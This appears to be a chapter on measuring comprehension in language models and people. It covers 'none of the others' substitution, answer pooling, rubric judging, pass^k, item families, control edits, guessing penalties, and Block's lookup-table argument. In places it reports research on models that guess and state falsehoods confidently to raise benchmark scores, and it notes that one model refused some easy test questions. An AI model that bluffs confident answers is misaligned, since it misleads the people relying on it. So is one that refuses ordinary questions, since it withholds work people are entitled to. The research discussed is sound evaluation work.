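Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" also stops an answerer from recognising it. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) did this for every item they tested in *None of the Others*. The new correct option has no connection with the question's wording, so the answerer has to reject every other option to reach it. The table shows the effect on MMLU in English.

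| Model | Original items | "None of the other answers" as the key |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops had probably been answering from memory. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below chance, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Exam writers often include "none of the others" as a wrong answer but rarely as the correct one, and a model that has learned this pattern will do badly even on questions it could otherwise answer.

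*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence of such habits. Across 28 models, scores fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" was the correct answer, but changed little when it was a distractor. When an option of this kind was correct, one small Llama model scored 32.3% if it was worded "None of the above" but 13.4% if it was worded "Answer not found", although the questions required the same knowledge. Training another on such items raised its score from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was correct, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was a distractor. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing "none" more readily.

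The evidence for memorisation is also mixed. Scores fell more on MMLU, which is public, than on a private Spanish exam (by 57% and 50% on average), as one would expect if models had memorised MMLU. But they also fell slightly more on the translated version of each exam than on the original, which memorisation would not explain.

The substitution can also leave a question without a clear answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure, and the correct answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a clinician checked 100 altered medical questions and kept only 68. Scores still fell on those 68, from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Unclear questions can't explain the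 whole drop, but testers who skip the check may overestimate it.

How often models choose "none" depends heavily on the distractors. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models correctly chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists of random wrong options. On a set of human rights cases, they did so for only 7% to 37% of lists containing an item's own distractors. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos were almost as confident in a distractor when the correct answer was missing as in their choices when it was present.

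This format also rewards some misconceptions. A learner who thinks that drivers leave a bigger gap because rain damages the brakes won't find that reason among the driving question's distractors, so they will choose "none of the others" and get the mark. The examiner can prevent this by asking anyone who chooses that option to write the correct answer.

### Pooling the options

Answer pooling keeps the correct answers but makes elimination harder. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took several questions about the same passage, put all their options into one list, and had models match each question to an option. A model could use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options, and the probability of guessing all five answers is

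1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.0000005

compared with 1/4⁵, or about 0.001, for five separate items.

That advantage is smaller if an answerer can tell which options belong to which question. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, 82% to 97% of a model's choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random choice. Someone who could always identify those four options would have the same odds of guessing correctly as without pooling. To benefit from pooling, the writer needs questions whose options are also plausible answers to the other questions.

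Pooling still lowered every model's score. In a second experiment, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions. Models could reply "none", and the last two columns of the table show how often they chose a wrong option instead.

| Model | Separate items | Pooled | Answered anyway, pooled | Answered anyway, separate items with "none" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
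| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 99.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 87.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 94.5% | 38.0% |

Eltahir and colleagues call the drop in score from separate to pooled items the elimination credit. They reason that a model that recognises the correct answer should find it in either list, while one that chose it as the least implausible of four options may prefer a different option in the pooled list. A 2024 paper, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, had already suggested that models answer by elimination. The credit was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 for Qwen2.5-7B, so ordinary multiple choice had understated the gap between the weaker model and the stronger one.

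To test whether the longer list itself lowered the scores, the researchers replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group, keeping the list the same length. Five models that had averaged 75.8% on separate items and 59.6% on pooled ones then averaged 84.2%, which is strong evidence that the plausible alternatives caused the drop. Some of those alternatives may have been correct, because three models used as a check flagged 7.5% of the questions as having a second acceptable answer in the pool. The tested models also answered without a thinking mode or with very little reasoning, so these scores may understate what they can do.

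### Matching free answers to a reference

Removing the options prevents the answerer from eliminating wrong ones or recognising the correct one, but someone then has to judge whether a free-text answer is right. In the method that Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the answerer sees only the question, and a model judges whether the reply means the same as a reference answer.

The first test used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. A small model used as the judge scored 0.97 for agreement with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marking the same model's multiple-choice answers scored only 0.26, mostly because the model often picked the right option on problems it couldn't solve without options.

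The reference answer makes the judge's task much easier. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with it and 0.72 without it. On science and general knowledge questions, over 80% of the errors strong judges made without a reference gave credit for wrong answers. Such errors are more serious here because they raise *g*. With a reference, recent models agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other.

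Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. For example, "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers without the list. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have one answer, which removed more than half of them and skewed the rest towards science and mathematics. Models scored over 20% lower on the remaining questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, when they had to write their own answers.

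*From Small to Large* (2026) reports that two medical models lost 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points when they had to answer without printed options. Such a drop reflects more than bluffing, because a doctor who recognises the right diagnosis in a list but can't recall its name also loses the point. Free answers can therefore lower *u* as well as *g*. They are better suited to testing whether someone can produce an answer than whether they can judge one.

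### Requiring a claim that can be wrong

An answerer can still bluff in free text by writing something vague but true, such as "wet conditions call for extra caution", or by naming several causes and hoping that the marker notices the right one. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model judge would credit such answers. *From Small to Large* reports that its judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one, but those are the easiest answers to mark.

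The remedy begins with the question, which should require a claim that could turn out to be false. For example:

"Why does a driver need a bigger gap on a wet road? Give one reason in one sentence. Then say whether that reason also applies (a) on a dry road covered in loose gravel and (b) on a dry, clean road with rain forecast for the evening."

The marker then applies a rule written in advance:

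| Criterion | Met if the answer says | Not met by |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Tyres grip a wet road less well, or slide on it more easily | "Wet roads are more dangerous" |
| Effect | The car needs a longer distance to stop | "The driver needs more time to react" |
| New cases | Yes for gravel and no for the forecast | "It depends", or yes to both |
| Commitment | One cause, with nothing that contradicts it | "It could be grip, visibility or the brakes" |

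An answer earns credit only if it meets all four criteria. The marker quotes the words that meet each one and ignores length, style and any extra remarks that are true.

Adding up points would be more lenient, but it lets minor details make up for a missing cause. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians wrote medical cases and broke the ideal answers into small criteria, each weighted by importance. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to meet the trivial criteria and miss the important ones, and 55 of the 108 most important criteria were met by none of them.

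The three model judges in that study agreed with experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of individual criteria. If errors are independent and equally likely on every criterion, a judge that accurate would mark all four criteria correctly for only 74% to 80% of good answers. A vague answer that misses two criteria would pass less than 1% of the time, because the judge would have to wrongly credit both. The rule therefore lowers *g* far more than *u*. But a fluent answer may mislead the judge on several criteria at once, so the true *g* is probably higher.

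The examiner can estimate how often the judge makes mistakes by having it grade some prepared answers before the real test. These should include vague but true statements, lists of several causes, and correct explanations in unusual words, such as "the water makes the car skate, so it stops later". If the judge credits the vague answers or the lists, the criteria need to be stricter. If it rejects the correct explanations, the criteria need to allow more ways of saying the same thing.

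## Scoring that discounts luck and instability

Accurate marking can still give credit for a lucky guess. An examiner can reduce the effect of luck by extending pair scoring to larger item families, which are sets of closely related items that test the same understanding and share one score. The strictest rule gives credit only if every answer in the family is right.

Suppose a family has four items with four options each, and passing requires answering all four correctly. A blind guesser passes with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Someone who understands the material but slips on 5% of items passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. This all-or-nothing scoring removes nearly all the luck, but it also fails about one in five of the people who should pass. The table compares it with a single item and with a more lenient rule.

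| Rule | Understands, slips on 5% of items | Blind guesser | A pass multiplies the odds of understanding by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 95% | 25% | 3.8 |
| At least three of four | 99% | 5% | 19 |
| All four | 81% | 0.4% | 209 |

The three-of-four rule passes more people who understand and fewer who guess than a single item does. But a writer often includes one item to catch a particular bluff, and under this rule a learner can fail that item and still pass. For example, a learner who answers by linking "rain" with "bigger gap" might get three items right and miss only the one about a forecast.

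These figures assume that the guesses are independent. A bluffer who finds one cue that works in all four items passes every time, so the items should have different answers and share as few cues as possible.

### Repeating the same question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testers have two ways of scoring repeated tries. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* tries is right, and pass^*k* (pronounced "pass hat *k*") is the probability that all of them are. If each try succeeds independently with probability θ, then:

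pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

pass^*k* = θᵏ

With four tries at a four-option question, a blind guesser has a pass@4 of 68% and a pass^4 of 0.4%. Pass@*k* suits programming, where a user can run each attempt and keep one that works, but it is a poor choice for an exam on understanding because it rewards luck more with every extra try.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an AI system completes the same task in all *k* tries, to measure how reliably such systems handle customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The tasks must therefore have differed, with GPT-4o completing some nearly every time and others rarely. Because tasks differ, a tester should calculate pass^*k* for each task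 and then take the average, rather than raise the average score to the power *k*.

The tester doesn't know θ and has to estimate both quantities from *n* tries, of which *c* succeeded. Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Then:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose a model succeeds on five of six tries. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI systems on business tasks, also gives the simpler estimate (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, which here is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. This estimate is too high on average, especially when there are few tries.

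*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these formulas are valid only if earlier attempts don't affect later ones. On a written test, each attempt therefore needs a new conversation, or the model will see its earlier answer and may repeat it. The method doesn't suit people, because they remember their answers.

Repeating a question also removes less luck from a score than asking a new one, because a model that always picks its most probable answer will repeat a lucky guess as reliably as an answer it knows.

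A tester can combine the two methods, for example by requiring four correct tries on each of four items. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of these 16 trials passes only 44% of the time. A blind guesser's chance of passing falls from 0.4% with one try per item to about one in four billion. Because 0.4% was already low, the extra tries add little protection against luck and mainly measure how consistent the model is.

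### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this 16-trial rule to questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The Google researchers began each family with a seed item that tested one simple skill. At least one of five models had to get the seed wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. The researchers wrote variants by changing names, the order of clauses or the picture. For example, one seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and its variants ask for the third letter, every vowel, or the second consonant. The correct answer could change, but the skill and difficulty were supposed to stay the same. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven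 models failed it.

Four people answered each of the 315 seeds with pen and paper, without calculators or web search, and got 80.3% right. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its seed. They then removed another 115 families for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys, which left 136 families of four items. People had scored 90.8% on the remaining seeds.

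That 90.8% baseline is somewhat inflated, because the same answers decided which seeds stayed, and none that stayed could have a score below 75%. It is also a single-try score, and people never saw the variants. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each of 16 trials would get all 16 right in only 21% of families. Real people would probably do better, since they tend to repeat their answers, but 90.8% is clearly the wrong figure to compare with a model's family score.

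Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each item and used the formula above to estimate how often a model would answer all four items in a family correctly on four tries each. The table shows seven of the models at their highest reasoning settings. The two middle columns are calculated from the published scores. The first assumes that all 16 trials are independent and equally hard. The second uses the model's actual pass^4 on single items and assumes only that the four items in a family are independent.

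| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if every trial were independent | All 16 right, if only the items were independent | All 16 right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
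| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

The actual scores are far above the first calculation because models tend to fail the same items repeatedly. For the stronger models, the scores are only slightly above the second calculation, which means that failing one item is a weak predictor of failing the others in its family.

Strict scoring also magnifies failures unrelated to understanding. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its family score by 4.4 percentage points. Careless execution also lowers scores. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.1% of families with little reasoning and 97.5% with more, so at the lower setting it failed many families that it could solve. On picture tasks, more reasoning raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

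A model judge sorted the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% to misreading an image, such as miscounting objects, and 8% to missing a changed detail, where the tested model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise. That 8% is about 0.8% of all attempts, but most of the exam's questions contain no such trap, so the figure doesn't show how often models fall for one. A second model judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The researchers only spot-checked the labels.

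### One failure in a family

A model that could not count objects at all should fail all four items in a counting family. Kelly and colleagues found that the 12 best models rarely fail a whole family this way. When one of these models failed anything in a family, it failed only one item in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. They conclude that lack of the underlying ability is rarely the reason top models fail.

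They also point out that nearly every model solved at least one of 16 tries in almost every family. That is weaker evidence, because a blind guesser on four-option questions would get at least one of 16 right 99% of the time. Many of the exam's questions ask for a number or a list of colours, which is harder to guess, but one success in 16 is still a lenient standard.

However, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from items that a model failed on all six tries, so random slips don't fully explain the failures. Different models also tended to fail the same item. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three items together produced 11. That variant must have been harder in some way, even though the researchers had checked that its logic matched that of the other items and that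 its answer was clear.

A model may have most of an ability but lack a part that only one item requires. For example, it may count separate keys correctly but miscount keys that overlap on a ring. A family score of zero doesn't distinguish this from a complete inability to count, so the examiner should also report how many items the model failed and whether it failed them every time.

The researchers' choice of items may exaggerate the effect. They kept only items that some model had failed, which favours items with their own peculiar difficulties. In a family of ordinary questions, failures might occur together more often. They also seem to occur together more often in weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passed 18.6% of families but would have passed 8% if its failures on different items had been independent, so it may lack some of these abilities more completely.

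### Measuring the effect of rewording

If a model's answer changes when one detail changes, the detail may not be the reason, because some models change their answers after almost any rewording. Control edits, which keep the correct answer the same, show how often this happens.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. When they swapped words like "he" and "she", a model based on DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of questions. It also changed its answer on 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The gender swap therefore changed only about seven more answers than paraphrasing did, so the 14.9% figure alone would overstate the model's gender bias.

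A fair comparison needs control edits of the right size. In another experiment, on whether patients could manage their symptoms at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to its gender swap:

1. They measured what share of the text's tokens the gender swap changed.
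2. They asked GPT-5.2 to reword the original, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share.
3. They measured the result and asked again if it missed the target by more than half a percentage point, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt came close enough, they used the nearest one that did not change too much.

Swapping one patient's gender changed a single token, and the matching control edit changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache". Matching worked for nearly all edits that changed at most 20% of the text but often failed for complete rewrites. Those failures are not a problem for minimal pairs, which differ in only a few words.

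Yang and colleagues compared the two rates with a paired test. They drew 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats, and kept each question's gender result and paraphrase result together. They calculated the difference between the two rates, then repeated the process 10,000 times. In 27% of these samples, gender swaps changed no more answers than paraphrases did, so the original difference could easily have been chance. Pairing matters because some questions are close calls, where any edit may change the answer, and this variation between questions could otherwise hide a difference between the edits.

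The result doesn't prove that gender had no effect. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, and gender swaps changed more answers than paraphrases in all but 3.8% of the samples for that model. The method can also detect obvious effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of a small Llama model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

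Repeating a question unchanged can miss instability that rewording it would reveal. In 24 comparisons, 14 edits changed answers more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 had no clear effect beyond that of a matched paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap between these results.

### Adding a control edit to a minimal pair

In the medical questions, neither edit should have changed the answer. In a minimal pair, the changed detail should change it and the control edit should not. The driving pair needs only one extra item:

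- Original: "After a dry week, rain is falling. Does a driver need a bigger gap than usual?" (yes)
- Changed detail: "falling" becomes "forecast". (no)
- Control edit: "usual" becomes "normal". (yes)

Each edit changes one word. The table shows how three answerers would respond.

| Answerer | Original | Changed detail | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands | Yes | No | Yes |
| Links "rain" with "bigger gap" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
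| Remembers the original and reverses its answer after any change | Yes | No | No |

The last answerer would pass the minimal pair without knowing anything about tyres, and only the control edit catches them.

With many such triples, the examiner can also test whether the changed detail has more effect than rewording. Suppose that in 100 triples, only the changed detail altered the model's answer in 18, only the control edit did in 8, both did in 12 and neither did in 62. The last two groups don't show which edit has more effect. If the model were reacting only to rewording, each of the other 26 triples would be equally likely to fall in either of the first two groups. The probability of 18 or more falling in the first group would then be 3.8%, which is fairly good evidence that the detail had some effect.

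This is McNemar's test. Passing it is not enough for a minimal pair, because an answerer who understands should change their answer almost every time. This model changed its answer in only 30 of the 100 triples, compared with 20 for the control edit, so the detail did not affect its answer in most of them. The examiner should report both rates and give credit for a triple only if all three answers are right.

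A poor control edit can spoil an item. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms, and the MMLU scores of 23 models fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Rearranging the sentences lowered them by only 1.6 points. But one synonym edit turned "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a well-known theory in psychology, into "Ladder of necessities". A student could know the theory and not recognise it under that name. Kostić and colleagues had told the model to preserve technical terms, so some of the drop may come from edits that didn't follow this instruction.

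*Brittlebench* checked samples of its edits and found that 99.8% kept the correct answer and the information needed to find it. "Ladder of necessities" might pass that check too, because it is still the best of the four options. The writer should therefore also check that the terms the question depends on are unchanged.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The scoring rules described so far reduce the credit a guesser earns, but they don't give anyone a reason to admit ignorance. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing can only help. An examiner can change that by deducting points for wrong answers.

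Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *w* points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answerer who has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*w*

Answering is worthwhile only if this is more than zero, which means that *p*/(1 − *p*) must be greater than *w*. If the examiner wants people to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold *t*, the expected score should be exactly zero at *p* = *t*. That gives:

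*w* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a point, when *t* = 0.25, and 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, when *t* = 0.75. A student who is 60% sure can expect to gain 0.60 − 0.40/3, or about 0.47 points, by answering with the smaller penalty. With the larger one, they can expect to lose 0.60 points, so they should leave the question blank.

The first rule is the traditional classroom correction for guessing on four-option questions. With *m* options, the teacher subtracts 1/(*m* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. A learner who can rule out two absurd options, however, has a 50% chance of being right and still gains a third of a point on average by guessing. To deter that kind of guess, the examiner needs a penalty of more than 1 point, which raises the confidence a learner needs to benefit from answering above 50%.

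The table shows the effect on three answerers who each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. The scores are averages.

| Scoring rule | Leaves the other 40 blank | Guesses the other 40 blindly | Rules out two options on the other 40, then guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| *t* = 0.25, penalty 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 73 |
| *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | 60 | −20 | 20 |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first row describes most AI testing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess. They consider this a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently. That explanation is plausible, but their analysis of scoring shows only that guessing raises expected scores under such rules, not how much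 this incentive has influenced training.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question, as some human exams do. The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Stating the penalty is fairer, and it also changes what the test measures. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model's score depends partly on whether its usual caution happens to suit the examiner's rule.

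*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. A tester can use them to check whether a model adjusts to the penalty by giving it the same items twice, once with a penalty of a third of a point and once with a penalty of 3 points. A model that judges its own confidence well should say "I don't know" more often the second time, and more than 75% of the answers it still gives should be right.

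The examiner should ask for an explicit "I don't know" rather than infer doubt from the wording of an answer, because cautious wording is only a weak sign of a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers that didn't.

Penalties also deter only people who know they are guessing. A learner who sincerely believes that rain makes drivers react more slowly will answer at any threshold. If that belief leads them to the right option, they get full marks, and the examiner needs another item to find the mistake.

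## What a pass or a failure shows about comprehension

An answerer could in principle have memorised the answers to every question on a test, however many the examiner adds. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that replies sensibly to anything a judge types but understands nothing.

### Block's machine

English has a finite number of words, so two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine storing the list finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins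 with all three sentences and types its fourth.

Such a machine would correctly answer every minimal pair and altered riddle that could be asked in an hour. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board, so that the intelligence in his moves is theirs.

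Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He excludes only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the fault of Block's machine, which gives prewritten replies, in its use of language and not in its inner workings. If that is right, a good enough question might expose the machine. A question about this morning's news could fail, because Block points out that the programmers could write the replies of an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. So correct answers alone can't logically guarantee understanding.

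### Dennett's reply

*Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defends the Turing test on practical grounds. Dennett thought people greatly underestimate how hard it is to hold an open conversation. A few unexpected questions are enough to expose a fake, because nobody could store answers to everything a judge might ask.

Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word English sentences, so an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even so, he argues that a machine need only be logically possible to support an argument about what intelligence is.

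Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, worked out how long a conversation must be before the table no longer fits. He assumed, very generously, that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters. The table outgrows the universe when

2ⁿ > 10²⁰⁰, or *n* > 200/log₁₀ 2 ≈ 664

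That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the conversation would still need to last less than five minutes.

A judge can't ask every possible question but can ask a random sample. If an answerer could handle only half of all possible questions, its probability of handling at least 75 of 100 random ones would be below 1 in 500 by Shieber's formula, and about 3 in 10 million by an exact calculation.

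This argument works only if the questions are unexpected. Each answer on a four-option test takes two bits to store, so the answer key to 1,000 published questions fits in 250 bytes, about the length of two sentences. A model also has to recognise the questions, but one trained on much of the public web may well do so. Even a newly written question may closely resemble published ones.

The argument also rules out only a complete table of answers. It doesn't rule out a short rule such as "say yes if the question mentions rain", which correctly answers a vast number of questions about stopping distances. Shieber claims to have answered Block's objection, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the Turing test is sufficient.

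Current models do more than look up stored answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved most of the disguised planning problems that it didn't recognise, and nobody could have stored those plans in advance. But models also repeat published solutions to riddles that have been changed so that those solutions no longer work. An examiner therefore has to ask how a model reached each answer, since the same model may recall one and work out the next.

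### Competence and performance

Someone can also understand the material and still answer wrongly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely an answerer's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers who test language models are suspicious of passes but usually treat failures as evidence that competence is missing.

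The answer format can make a failure misleading. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Models often do better when the probabilities are compared. A model that fails the direct question may therefore be sensitive to grammar but poor at making explicit judgements about it.

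A model can also fail because it is given too little computation. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat its processing steps before it answers. It had to complete a WinoGrande sentence about somebody who puts glow sticks in jars and then needs larger jars because something is too big. With a few steps the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few steps would have recorded the failure as a lack of common sense.

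Such explanations for a failure can turn into excuses. In one dispute, models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly. A tester can check the defenders' explanation by testing counting alone and by supplying a tool that counts. If the model counts correctly and still fails the puzzles, counting isn't the explanation. The tester should also decide in advance whether counting is part of the ability being tested, or the two sides will end up arguing about that instead.

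A pass needs the same scrutiny, because it may come from a narrower skill, such as reconstructing a hidden question from its options.

### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Developmental psychologists have long had to distinguish ability from its expression. Babies who drop toys seem not to know that things fall, but babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends the same care with machines and uses research on image recognition to draw up three conditions for a fair comparison.

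The first is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

The second is to give people the same limits as the machine. Programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled some patterns of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle", which looked absurd. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

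The third is to adapt the task to each answerer, much as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Programs' accuracy also dropped sharply when researchers selected patches to suit programs. It had seemed to decline gradually when they used patches selected to suit people.

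The same conditions apply to written tests. In one study of sentences with several nested clauses, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better. The comparison on altered riddles needs a similar correction, because most of the people who solved them didn't know the originals. It would be fairer to teach people the published answers first and test them on the altered versions some weeks later.

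Testers should also measure how well people answer the questions instead of assuming that they would be right. People got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and Firestone argues that the gap can't be explained by poor vision, the answer format, or a mismatched task. Those networks are old and limited to images, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't show how current models would perform.

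### Comprehension as pattern matching

When a model fails a question, researchers often conclude that it "only matches patterns". On another view, comprehension is itself a kind of pattern matching, and people who understand use different patterns from people who don't. The table shows how learners with four different patterns would answer when asked whether a driver needs a bigger gap than usual.

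| Pattern the learner uses | Rain falling | Dry road, rain forecast | Dry road, loose gravel | Dry road, worn brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" goes with a bigger gap | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A wet road needs a bigger gap | Yes | No | No | No |
| Less grip needs a bigger gap | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A longer stopping distance needs a bigger gap | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last learner gets every case right. Each new case exposes a narrower pattern, but no column marks where matching ends and comprehension begins. Millière and Rathkopf similarly hold that a stored table of sums is not competence at addition, because it can't handle new sums, but that a general method is, even if no person adds that way.

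Opponents can object that a learner might apply the last pattern perfectly without understanding why a car that takes longer to stop needs more room. This objection can be tested only if it predicts a wrong answer in some case, such as when the car in front is towed on a rigid bar and can't stop separately. In *Turing's Brainchild*, a later commentary on Turing, Dennett holds that whatever thinking is, its effects in the world should reveal it.

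Experiments can still answer three narrower questions, whichever view is right. A minimal pair shows whether the answerer uses the decisive detail. Cases such as gravel and worn brakes show whether the answerer can apply the idea beyond rain, provided the answerer hasn't studied those cases too. Control edits and repeated tries show whether the answers are stable.

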